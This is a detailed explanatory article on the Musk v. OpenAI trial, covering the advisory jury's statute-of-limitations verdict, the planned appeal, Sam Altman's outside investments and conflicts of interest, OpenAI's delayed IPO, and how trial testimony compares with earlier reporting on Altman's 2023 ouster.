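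Musk asked the court in February 2026 to keep the findings from the jury. His lawyers argued that OpenAI would present a one-sided summary while limiting their ability to examine the review's scope and independence, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026). They also feared that jurors would defer to a prominent law firm instead of judging the facts themselves. The judge largely agreed. The order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California shows that, besides the press release, she saw no basis for admitting the board's resolutions about the review or a social media post by Murati.

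Jurors heard about the investigation from Zilis, but the order kept out its conclusions, including one that would have helped Musk. WilmerHale had concluded that the old board accurately explained its decision when it publicly accused Altman of not being "consistently candid." Altman testified that he doubted this was the full reason.

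## From "stole a charity" to the verdict

The lawyers made their closing arguments to the advisory jury on 14 May. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo had repeated the line "You can't steal a charity" throughout the trial. Molo used the testimony about Altman's honesty to support it. He argued, roughly, that Musk gave OpenAI money for a charitable purpose, and that jurors should not believe Altman's denial that he had promised to keep the organization out of profit-making, because his own board had not believed him. Molo concluded that the change to a for-profit business betrayed the charity and its donor.

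"The defendants absolutely need you to believe Sam Altman," Molo told the jury, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). "If you cannot trust him, if you don't believe him, they cannot win."

### The purpose of the gifts

Musk first had to show that his donations had created a charitable trust. Fortune (2025) reported in March that Judge Gonzalez Rogers thought the whole case would depend on this question.

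Musk's lawyers relied on messages from 2015, when Altman asked Musk to donate $30 million over five years. Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went "in what turns out to be the wrong direction." Weeks later Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

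These messages leave little doubt that both men had a nonprofit in mind. But Musk raised a concern without setting a condition, and a nonprofit can own a company. Musk testified that he could accept a for-profit arm with capped returns, so he needed to prove a narrower restriction that OpenAI later broke. Lovely pointed out in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* that no contract set one out. Jurors would therefore have had to infer it from exchanges like these.

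Musk's lawyers also relied on California's law on charitable fundraising. On 30 April both sides filed arguments over whether OpenAI and Altman had "solicited" Musk's donations under that law, Xu reported. Musk argued that it let donors sue a charity that asked for their money and then misused it. OpenAI replied that the law created no trust and that the judge should not mention this theory to the jury. Altman's request for $30 million would have been useful evidence of solicitation, but Musk would still have had to show misuse.

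### Altman's denial

At a hearing in January, the judge said a jury must decide whether Altman had promised Musk, when OpenAI was founded, that it would not become a for-profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). During the trial she said the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026).

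On 13 May, with the jury out of the room, Molo and OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt argued over whether to correct something Molo had said while questioning Altman. Molo called it "ironic" to focus on his words when, he said, Altman had clearly been lying. The judge cut him off, saying "This entire trial is a giant irony," Wang reported.

Molo was wrong to say that the defendants could not win without Altman's word. Musk had to prove that the trust existed, so jurors who disbelieved Altman's denial would still have needed evidence of a promise. Brockman and Sutskever also denied there was one, and Zilis, whom Musk's side had called, knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. The defendants won on a question where their main evidence was what Musk had known and written.

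### From misleading a board to breaking a promise

Musk's lawyers had good evidence that the board had lost trust in Altman, because the directors said so when they fired him. Law360 reported that the lawyers also cited the firing as a sign that Altman and Brockman no longer served the charity's mission. But in its announcement, the board accused only Altman, and only of a lack of candor with the directors. In the testimony that reporters published, neither Toner nor McCauley cited the creation of the for-profit arm as a reason for firing him. McCauley saw overseeing that business as part of her job.

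Musk's argument is weakest where he goes from the directors' complaints to a broken promise. The directors complained mainly about what Altman told them, or failed to tell them, in 2022 and 2023, years after Musk stopped his quarterly donations and OpenAI announced its for-profit arm.

The Federal Rules of Evidence usually bar lawyers from using a person's bad character to prove what he did on a particular occasion, but allow them to attack a witness's truthfulness. Molo could therefore ask jurors to doubt what Altman told them in court, but the rules would usually bar him from using evidence that Altman misled directors in 2023 as proof that he betrayed Musk in 2019.

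Musk's remaining claims also did not depend on a lie. A chief executive can breach a charitable trust by openly putting its assets to another use, and dishonesty alone does not establish a breach if donors attached no conditions to their gifts.

Altman's alleged habit of telling people what they wanted to hear gave Molo a better link between the two periods. Murati complained of it in her deposition, and there are hints of it in 2017, when Altman told Musk he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit and, according to Brockman's notes, discussed a B-corp with his colleagues two months later. But Musk seems to have made no more quarterly gifts after Altman's message, so he could have relied on it only when he continued to pay the office rent. The rent made up only a third of his donations, and he had paid some of it before the message.

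Molo also responded to OpenAI's point that the charity was now very rich. He told the jury that a robber who takes $1 million from a bank cannot defend himself by pointing to the $100 million he left behind. He also compared OpenAI's for-profit arm to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. He said the OpenAI Foundation had hired employees only a month before the trial and mainly made grants instead of doing AI research.

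Molo's comparisons fairly answer the idea that a large endowment excuses a breach, but he assumed that there had been a theft. The nonprofit received a stake in the for-profit company in exchange for its staff and technology. Jurors would have had to decide whether the terms of Musk's gifts allowed that exchange, and they could learn very little about that from how candid Altman was with his directors in 2023.

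### OpenAI's closing argument

In her closing argument for OpenAI, Sarah Eddy told jurors there was no evidence that Musk's gifts were restricted or that OpenAI's leaders had committed to keeping it a nonprofit. She said Musk was claiming that his donations came with strings "strong enough to last forever" and gave him "perpetual rights over OpenAI." According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026), she concluded that he "does not have a charitable trust to enforce."

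Eddy overstated her case by saying there was no evidence. The 2015 messages and Altman's September 2017 email were some evidence of a commitment, and in January the judge had found enough evidence on Musk's side to justify a trial. Her stronger argument was that none of it spelled out a lasting ban on a for-profit arm.

She also told the jury to discount Musk's complaints because he had joined many discussions about a for-profit subsidiary before leaving the board. Brockman, Altman and Zilis had all described those talks. The talks make it hard to believe that Musk considered profit-making a betrayal in itself, but they do not show that he agreed to the structure OpenAI eventually chose, since he had wanted to control the company and the others refused.

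Eddy answered the attack on Altman's credibility by attacking Musk's. She called Musk "the witness whom no document and no other witness corroborates" and said every other important witness corroborated Altman. Savitt had introduced this theme in his opening statement by telling jurors to expect "a tale of two Elons," according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). Eddy's comparison was mostly fair about the alleged promise but not about Altman's honesty in general, because Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had all given evidence against him. Bloomberg's account of her closing includes no reply to their evidence, and OpenAI did not strictly need one to defeat the two remaining claims.

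The defendants also raised two defenses that did not depend on the terms of the gifts. One was "unclean hands," a rule that lets a court refuse to help a plaintiff who has behaved wrongly in the same matter. OpenAI based it on Musk's efforts to hire away its employees for a rival AI business. The other was that Musk had sued too late.

### When Musk had reason to know

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. Because he filed the federal suit on 5 August 2024, OpenAI had to prove that the alleged harm occurred before 5 August 2021. The limit for unjust enrichment was two years, so the cut-off for that claim was 5 August 2022. Musk could still sue over earlier harm if he had not known of it, had no reason to suspect it, and could not have discovered it with reasonable diligence.

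*How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* (Subburam, 2026), an essay comparing AI-drafted arguments, sets out the evidence on both sides. Musk admitted receiving a 2019 term sheet that proposed the for-profit arm, and he knew that Microsoft had invested $1 billion that year. In September 2020 he tweeted that OpenAI seemed "the opposite of open" and was "essentially captured by Microsoft."

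The tweet was particularly damaging because, if the three years began when Musk posted it, they ended in September 2023, five months before he filed his first suit, in state court.

Musk answered that a for-profit arm with capped returns did not violate the nonprofit's goal. He said Altman had assured him in 2019 that all investors understood they "should never expect a profit." He also testified that, after the 2020 tweet, Altman texted him that OpenAI was staying on its mission as a nonprofit. By Musk's account, the breach was not complete, or at least not apparent to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion. Law360 dates his realization to late 2022 and Daily Journal dates it to the 2023 deal, but either date would have made both claims timely.

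Musk's explanation depended on a real difference between the 2019 structure and the 2023 deal. Daily Journal reported that the deal removed OpenAI's profit caps, but Piedmont Exedra reported that Microsoft's cap ended with the 2025 restructuring. Law360 described a Microsoft stake that grew by 20 percent a year. If the cap was rising at that rate, the 2023 deal might have loosened it without removing it, which would make the change from 2019 smaller than Musk claimed.

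Altman's honesty could have mattered more here than on any other legal question. If he had given Musk false reassurance in 2020, Musk might have had a good excuse for waiting to sue. But Musk told the jury that he had stopped donating because he was losing trust in his co-founders. That early distrust made it harder to argue that he had reasonably taken Altman's word three years later.

Before trial, the defendants had twice asked the judge to end the case on this ground. She refused both times because the two sides disagreed about the facts, and left the dispute to the jury.

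### The verdict of 18 May

The jury of six women and three men began deliberating at 8:30 on Monday morning. They had heard 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. While they deliberated, the judge started the remedies phase. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, had been testifying for about an hour when a court official handed the judge a note at 10:23 saying the jury had reached a verdict.

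The jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought both claims too late. They answered only the questions about the statute of limitations, as shown by the verdict form reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Law360 wrote that the jury "cleared" OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching the trust, but the jurors made no finding on that question.

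The jurors did not have to discuss Musk's other evidence, so their quick decision is not a sign that they thought little of it. They could also have believed his account of when he learned of the breach and still decided that a reasonable person would have become suspicious sooner.

The claim against Microsoft failed too. Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, had argued that the dispute was not the company's business. In his closing, he noted that Microsoft had played little part in the trial and told the jury, "I think you all know why that is." Daily Journal reported that the jury also rejected this claim as too late, but Law360 reported that the jurors never reached it. Law360's version fits the claim better, because Musk accused Microsoft of aiding a breach of trust. Local News Matters explained that this accusation could not succeed once he had lost the claim for the breach itself.

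Gonzalez Rogers, who had said she would very likely follow the jury, accepted the verdict at once and dismissed all three claims. She said she had been ready to do so because "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). She also told the parties that she would issue a brief written ruling.

### The questions nobody answered

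No court decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI breached it, or whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves unjustly. The jury also left open whether Microsoft knew of any breach and whether Musk had unclean hands.

The jury did not rule on Altman's honesty. Jurors could even have found for Musk on both claims without deciding whether Altman lied to Murati about a safety review or misquoted McCauley.

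Both sides described the outcome as if the jury had decided more than it had. Savitt said the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts," and that Musk had held back his claims to use as a weapon against a competitor. The jury made no finding about his motives or about most of his story. Musk wrote that there was "no question" Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity," which the jury had not found either. Molo was more careful. He said only that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust" and that he thought the evidence for one was strong.

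### "A calendar technicality"

Musk complained that the judge and jury had ruled "just on a calendar technicality." He was right that they had not decided whether OpenAI had wronged him. Savitt replied, "It's not a technical decision, it's a substantive one."

The law is closer to Savitt's view. When federal courts decide claims under state law, they apply the state's deadlines because they consider those deadlines part of the state's substantive law. The deadlines exist because memories fade, documents disappear, and people eventually need to know that no one can still challenge what they have done. All three concerns applied here. Witnesses were trying to remember conversations from 2017, and investors had put billions of dollars into a company whose structure Musk had known about since 2019.

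Musk wrote, "The only question is WHEN they did it!" The date mattered because he had lost the right to sue if he had reason to know what they did before the cut-off, whatever else the evidence showed.

He also warned that the outcome would set "a precedent to loot charities." A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and this one concerned a single donor's delay. State attorneys general can also enforce a charity's duties, though those of California and Delaware did not object to OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

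### The planned appeal

Molo told the judge, "Our intention is to appeal," according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The Decoder's article describes only his announcement, although its headline presents him as already appealing.

A losing party must usually wait to appeal until the trial court has dealt with every claim in the case. Only three of Musk's claims had gone to trial, and the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending. A judge can enter final judgment on some claims early if she finds no good reason for delay. Molo said he expected to ask for permission to appeal without waiting for the rest.

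The advisory jury complicates any appeal. Appeals courts normally give great weight to a jury's view of the facts, but Northwestern University law professor Shari Diamond said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict has "no standing" with a higher court. The judge has to make her own findings of fact and explain her legal conclusions, and the appeals court reviews those.

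That standard still favors OpenAI, because an appeals court overturns a trial judge's factual findings only if they are clearly wrong, and when Musk had reason to know of the alleged breach is largely a factual question. Goldman, citing Reuters, reported that the judge suggested Musk might have difficulty on appeal for this reason. Musk would have a better chance with a legal argument, for example that the judge misunderstood when a breach of trust is complete, because appeals courts decide legal questions without deferring to the trial judge.

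He might also criticize how she reached her decision. Her remark that substantial evidence supported the jury sounds like the test for reviewing a binding verdict, but here she had to decide the facts herself. A written ruling with her own findings would largely resolve that objection. If the findings were too brief to review, the appeals court could send the case back for fuller ones, though that might not change the result.

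On 1 July Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate the remaining disputes, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). His assignment covers the antitrust claims, any counterclaims and "all claims that have not reached Final Judgment." That wording would include the claims tried in May if Gonzalez Rogers had not yet entered final judgment on them.

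Musk's companies have a separate antitrust case against OpenAI in Texas. X Corp and SpaceX's AI business accused Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to monopolize the AI chatbot market. Apple settled in September, and a jury in Fort Worth is due to hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, 凤凰网科技 reported on 26 November.

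## Altman's investments and OpenAI's plan to go public

While cross-examining Altman on 12 May, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Molo argued that Altman had used his position at OpenAI to make his own investments more valuable. Unlike Brockman, Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly, so without the list Molo would have had difficulty arguing that Altman had profited from the charity.

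### The companies on the list

The table covers the five companies that reporters described in most detail.

| Company | Business | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Nuclear fusion | About $1.65 billion | Agreements in 2024 and March 2026 |
| Stripe | Payments | $633 million | A deal on unknown terms |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-aging drugs | $258 million | A deal on unknown terms |
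| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million | A $10 billion computing deal |
| Reddit | Online forums | None (more than $600 million when it went public in 2024) | A $200 million data deal in 2024 |

The other four were Lattice, which makes software for managing staff; the AI device maker Humane; the drug developer Formation Bio; and an AI company called Software Applications.

The Cerebras deal is by far the largest whose value is known, but it gave Altman little reason to favor the company. If his stake doubled in value, he would gain about $3 million, and Forbes estimates his fortune at $4 billion.

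Molo had a stronger case over Reddit. He said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations while he held a large stake in Reddit. Altman replied that the board was to approve any final terms and that he "had other people in the room." He called the arrangement a "standard corporate recusal." According to GeekWire, he also said that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about the matter.

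Recusal usually means staying out of the negotiations as well as the final decision. The board's approval protected OpenAI from an obviously bad deal, but directors who see only the finished terms cannot easily tell whether another negotiator would have got a lower price.

### The Helion agreements

Helion, based in Everett, Washington, is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant. It has no revenue, but private investors have valued it at $5.4 billion. Altman, who was friends with the founders, first invested in 2015 and became chair of the board that year. In 2021 he provided $375 million of a $500 million funding round. He told the jury that he owned roughly a third of the company.

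Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. This was probably the deal that troubled Shivon Zilis and that Altman and Brockman reportedly did not vote on after disclosing their investments.

OpenAI signed its first agreement with Helion in 2024. Altman said it gave OpenAI the opportunity to buy power later, and that OpenAI had not yet bought or received any. He was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. He knew of a second agreement, made in March 2026, but said he was not familiar with its details. He left Helion's board that month so the two companies could explore future partnerships, according to a Helion spokesperson.

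*The Wall Street Journal* had reported in April that Altman proposed a much larger transaction, in which OpenAI would invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times the previous figure (quoted in a letter to Altman from the House Oversight Committee, 2026). His own stake would have been worth over $10 billion on paper. Some employees reportedly avoided an internal chat channel about the proposal because they feared their messages might end up in court. Helion's spokesperson said Altman had recused himself from "a potential deal" with OpenAI. He could have proposed the investment before recusing himself. It is unclear whether the March agreement was related to the proposal.

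When Molo asked what his recusals had meant in practice, Altman said they covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms." Under that definition, a chief executive could still suggest and recommend a deal, as Altman had done in 2022. His recommendation would carry weight with directors who relied on him for information, and with employees who knew that he owned much of the other company. Altman also acknowledged that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, and until March he did this while chairing an energy company.

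Helion may still be a sensible supplier for OpenAI. Microsoft has agreed to buy electricity from Helion's first commercial plant starting in 2028, so Altman was not the only one who took the company seriously.

Altman's dealings with Helion are better evidence of a conflict of interest than of dishonesty, because OpenAI's directors apparently knew about his investment and he explained his narrow use of "recused" when Molo asked. But the directors found out about his ownership of the startup fund by chance, which counts against his broader claim, reported by The Mendocino Voice, that he had fully disclosed his conflicts.

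The board that took over after the ouster set up an audit committee to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman. OpenAI disclosed no details, according to the *Journal* report quoted in the House letter. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the committee examined the Helion agreements or set conditions for them. Altman himself gave the explanation that the board wanted him in the Reddit talks.

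### Why shareholders would care

Altman's lack of OpenAI shares was reassuring while people thought of OpenAI mainly as a charity, because he could not get rich by abandoning its mission. Shareholders might see his lack of shares as a problem. Republican state attorneys general wrote that his finances had "only limited alignment with OpenAI's financial performance," according to Infinity Compliance's *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*.

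If OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million, for example, OpenAI's owners would bear the cost, while Altman would gain roughly $30 million through his stake in Helion. But his job and reputation depend on OpenAI's success, which gives him reason to avoid a bad deal. Giving him OpenAI stock would align his interests more closely with its shareholders', but it would also support Musk's complaint that OpenAI's leaders were enriching themselves.

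Before selling shares to the US public, a company must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. Most of it is the prospectus that investors read. SEC rules require the prospectus to describe transactions worth more than $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest, and to explain how the company approves them. It must also describe major risks and important lawsuits, and identify which directors are independent.

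When a company first sells shares to the public, it must disclose insiders' transactions from about the last three financial years. A prospectus issued in the first half of 2027 would still have to cover 2024, when OpenAI signed its first agreement with Helion.

The rules generally make an exception when an insider's only interest is a shareholding in the other company and insiders together own less than 10 percent of it. Altman's stake in Helion is far too large for this exception, but his stake in Cerebras might qualify. The prospectus could therefore include a good deal of information about Helion but omit his interest in the $10 billion Cerebras deal.

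Altman would have to sign the registration statement as chief executive. If it contained an important false statement or omission, investors who lost money could sue OpenAI without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. So Altman's reply to the former directors, that he had not tried to deceive them, would not be a defense for OpenAI.

### Requests from Congress and the states

The two main official requests about Altman's investments were not reactions to his testimony. James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to him on 8 May, four days before he testified. The committee was investigating whether nonprofits' investments artificially raised the value of companies in which the nonprofits' leaders held stakes. Comer asked for a briefing on the audit committee, and for all documents since 2015 about the audit committee and OpenAI's conflict-of-interest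 policies, by 22 May. It is unclear whether OpenAI complied.

Comer relied mainly on press reports, including one about Brockman's testimony that he owned part of Altman's family fund. Comer also quoted a *Journal* report that the old board wanted Altman out because it knew so little about his investments. That explanation goes further than Toner's testimony, in which the startup fund was only one of several problems.

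Ten Republican state attorneys general, led by Montana's Austin Knudsen, wrote to SEC chair Paul Atkins on 12 May, the day Altman testified. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* names all ten states, though Infinity Compliance listed only six. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing." The trial evidence doesn't support so strong an accusation, since he apparently disclosed his interest in Helion and the board was to approve the Reddit terms.

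The attorneys general asked the SEC to make sure OpenAI's filings disclosed conflicts of interest, important relationships and executives' transactions. They argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of the shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). The term fits funds that track a stock index, because they have to buy whatever the index includes, but other pension funds could decline to invest.

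The letter was a request to the SEC and did not open an investigation. The SEC declined to comment. It already reviews the registration statements of companies going public, so the letter may have made little difference. The SEC usually publishes its correspondence with a company some weeks after finishing a review, which could eventually show whether it questioned OpenAI about Altman.

On 26 May, private watchdog groups also asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate senior OpenAI executives' investments in Cerebras, according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Bosses Face Sacramento Heat Over Cerebras Chip Ties* (2026). It is unclear whether Bonta acted on the petition.

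In June, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, and New York served a subpoena, an order to hand over records. The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) reported that the subpoena covered advertising, user data, minors and internal policies. PBS News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* also described the investigation as being about harm to users. Altman's outside investments do not seem to have been a subject of the investigation.

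### The delayed share sale

In November 2025, OpenAI was not yet working toward an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Senator Elizabeth Warren cited in a letter to the company. By the time of the trial, investors and officials expected an IPO. OpenAI had announced a private funding round in March that valued it at $852 billion.

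Musk's lawsuit was a serious obstacle to going public. The $134 billion at stake was nearly a sixth of that valuation, and while the case was pending, investors could not know who would run the company or whether its for-profit structure would survive. The verdict removed the immediate threat, although Musk planned to appeal.

On 8 June, three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI said it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC. The company had not decided when to sell shares and was still weighing the advantages of staying private (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Such a filing takes months to prepare, so the work probably began before the verdict, although OpenAI may have waited for the trial to end before submitting it.

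The sale was then delayed for other reasons. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would go public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not rush, according to Estrada's *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026). Later that month the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026).

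By December OpenAI had lowered its fundraising target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. It had received about $11 billion by early November and has extended the deadline for investors. It now plans to go public in the first half of 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), which relayed a *Financial Times* report. Two of its competitors have already gone public. SpaceX, which now runs Musk's AI business, did so in June, and Anthropic did so in November.

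Investors complained mainly about money. Landymore (2026), also citing the *Financial Times*, reported in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that they were frustrated by how little they could see of OpenAI's finances and worried about its spending. The company had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter. In September it told investors to expect annualized revenue of $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than the figure it had given them a month earlier. The reduction is a reason to want audited figures, but it is little evidence about Altman's personal honesty, since the reports do not trace the earlier figure to him.

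The draft registration statement that OpenAI filed in June is still confidential, so the public cannot yet see what OpenAI tells investors about Helion, Altman's other holdings or Musk's lawsuit. The headline of Chang (2026), *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, nevertheless suggests that the filing revealed Altman's conflicts. OpenAI must publish the registration statement at least 15 days before it starts formally presenting the offering to investors.

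## How the trial record compares with earlier reporting

Journalists had published most of the accusations against Altman before the trial, usually citing anonymous sources. In court, several of the people involved repeated them under oath and under their own names. That makes the accusations more credible, but a witness who had earlier told a reporter the same thing is still only one source.

### What journalists had already published

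In December 2023, *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times* and *The New Yorker* reported that Altman had misrepresented McCauley's view of Toner to other directors. The publications cited unnamed people who knew about the board's discussions.

Toner told her story in a podcast interview in May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) called her one of the "ringleaders" of the firing. Toner said two executives, whom she did not name, had sent the directors screenshots of Altman lying and manipulating people, and that both had since tried to play down what they told the board.

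Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, published the most detailed account in March 2025, as an excerpt from her book on Altman. Al-Sibai reports in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Hagey based it on dozens of interviews with insiders. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi listed the excerpt's main claims, including the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo's safety review and Murati's role as the source of many screenshots. Thezvi had argued since 2023 that Altman deserved to be fired.

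Karen Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees for an article in *The Atlantic*, adapted from her 2025 book *Empire of AI*. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes her as writing that, shortly before the ouster, Altman was "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency." She also reported that Sutskever told three directors he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI." By June 2025, Fortune (2025) had reported that two executives, Murati and Sutskever, had questioned Altman's suitability.

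*The New Yorker* published an investigation of Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz three weeks before the trial. Farrow wrote that they had interviewed more than 100 people, according to IBTimes UK. They also drew on memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

The table compares six claims with the sworn evidence.

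| Claim | Early report | Basis of that report | What the sworn evidence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman misstated legal advice about GPT-4 Turbo's safety review | Hagey, March 2025 | Insiders and screenshots | Murati confirmed it, but said the review took place |
| Altman misquoted McCauley to push Toner off the board | Several outlets, December 2023 | Unnamed people | McCauley confirmed that she had been misquoted |
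| Murati helped bring about the ouster | *The New York Times*, early 2024 | Unnamed people | Sutskever said most or all of his memo's screenshots came from her |
| The directors fired Altman because they could not trust him | The board, November 2023; Toner, May 2024 | Their own experience | Toner repeated it, and McCauley confirmed specific incidents |
| The directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter | Toner, May 2024 | Her own experience | Zilis confirmed that the board had no warning |
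| Sutskever had been waiting for a chance to replace Altman | Hagey, March 2025 | Insiders | Sutskever confirmed it and said he had considered it for at least a year |

### How much of the testimony is independent

Only Altman, Murati and Jason Kwon had first-hand knowledge of what Altman told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo and what Kwon had told Altman. Hagey, Hao and the *New Yorker* reporters interviewed many people, but anyone besides those three could have added little on this point. The screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and thezvi presumed she was also one of Hagey's sources, though he said he had no inside information. Her testimony is therefore better seen as the original source speaking openly than as independent confirmation of the earlier reports.

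Murati's testimony also gives little support to Hao's suggestion that Altman wanted to get around safety processes to save time, because she described her concerns as purely about management.

Sutskever's testimony is a more independent check on Hagey's article. He said at his deposition that he had not spoken to her, so her account of his thinking evidently came from other people. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy read him two sentences from the article. He agreed that he had been waiting until the "board dynamics" allowed Altman's replacement, but he corrected the statement that he had expected employees to cheer the firing, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

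Hagey also reported that Sutskever began looking to replace Altman after Altman promised control of research to both him and Jakub Pachocki, another OpenAI researcher. This is probably the episode involving "Jakub" in Sutskever's deposition, so a participant's testimony supports Hagey's account.

Some trial coverage was less accurate about the timing than Hagey's article. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* said in its headline that Sutskever had spent a year building the "dossier," but a year was how long he had been considering Altman's removal.

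The sworn evidence added less to the accusation that Altman misquoted McCauley than it might seem. In mid-2024, Toner was the only person who had made the accusation under her own name. McCauley has now said under oath that Altman misquoted her, but she may have been one of the anonymous sources in 2023. Sutskever, who reportedly heard the misquotation, could settle what Altman told him. But in the published part of his deposition, he said only that he and Altman had discussed asking Toner to leave and that he did not remember "the specifics." The public still has no sworn account from him of what thezvi considered a lie serious enough to justify the firing by itself.

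The testimony added the most to earlier reporting on Murati's and Sutskever's roles. In early 2024, when both still worked at OpenAI, Sutskever's lawyer denied that Sutskever had approached the board. According to Fortune, Toner has since testified that Sutskever came to her with his concerns.

Murati's lawyer denied that she had approached the board to get Altman fired, and said Altman already knew about all the feedback she had given. This denial is better supported, since Murati had apparently given Altman her complaints in 2022, and it was Sutskever who gave the directors the memo. But Sutskever's testimony suggests she did much more than give Altman feedback. He said that he and Murati had long discussed removing Altman, and he thought she had supplied the memo's screenshots of texts between Altman and Brockman.

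The trial record also makes Toner's 2024 interview less persuasive. She described screenshots from two executives, which sounded like two sets of evidence. If the executives were Murati and Sutskever, as several news reports suggested, most of the screenshots came from one person.

thezvi argued in 2025 that either the board had a duty to fire Altman or its members were "outright lying about what happened." Sutskever's deposition points to another possibility, at least for the incidents the directors had not witnessed. He honestly believed what Murati told him, and the directors could have relied on him just as honestly and been wrong about some of the details.

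### What earlier reporting adds

Altman defended himself more fully in public in 2024 than in the testimony that reporters quoted. Responding to Toner's interview, he suggested that ChatGPT's release had not seemed important enough to report to the board beforehand. OpenAI had offered the underlying model to outside developers since March 2022, and people inside the company had thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research preview. These facts make his failure to tell the board look less like concealment, but they do not show what the directors had asked to be told. Nobody has published a rule that Altman broke by staying silent.

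OpenAI also said in 2024 that it had put its startup fund in Altman's name because that was the quickest way to get started, and that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary. He gave up ownership that spring. This explanation is consistent with his testimony about the fund, but it doesn't explain why he didn't tell the directors about his ownership.

Earlier reporting is also better evidence of why Altman left Y Combinator in 2019 than the thirdhand story in Sutskever's memo. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the firm's leaders asked Altman to resign because his growing commitment to OpenAI had annoyed longtime partners. Paul Graham, a Y Combinator co-founder, said it would be wrong to call this a firing because Altman agreed immediately. Graham later said Altman had been given a choice between his jobs at Y Combinator and OpenAI. These accounts confirm that Altman left under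 pressure, but not that he left because of the behavior described in the memo.

Hagey reported that after Murati complained about Altman's management, he brought the head of human resources to their one-on-one meetings until Murati said she would not share her feedback with the board. If true, this would be evidence that he tried to keep information from the directors. The memo probably describes the same events, because its section on "subtle retaliation" against Murati mentions Diane Yoon's presence at their meetings. Press accounts of Murati's video testimony do not quote her on the subject, and most of the testimony they do quote is about how Altman treated executives.

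### What journalists concluded from the trial

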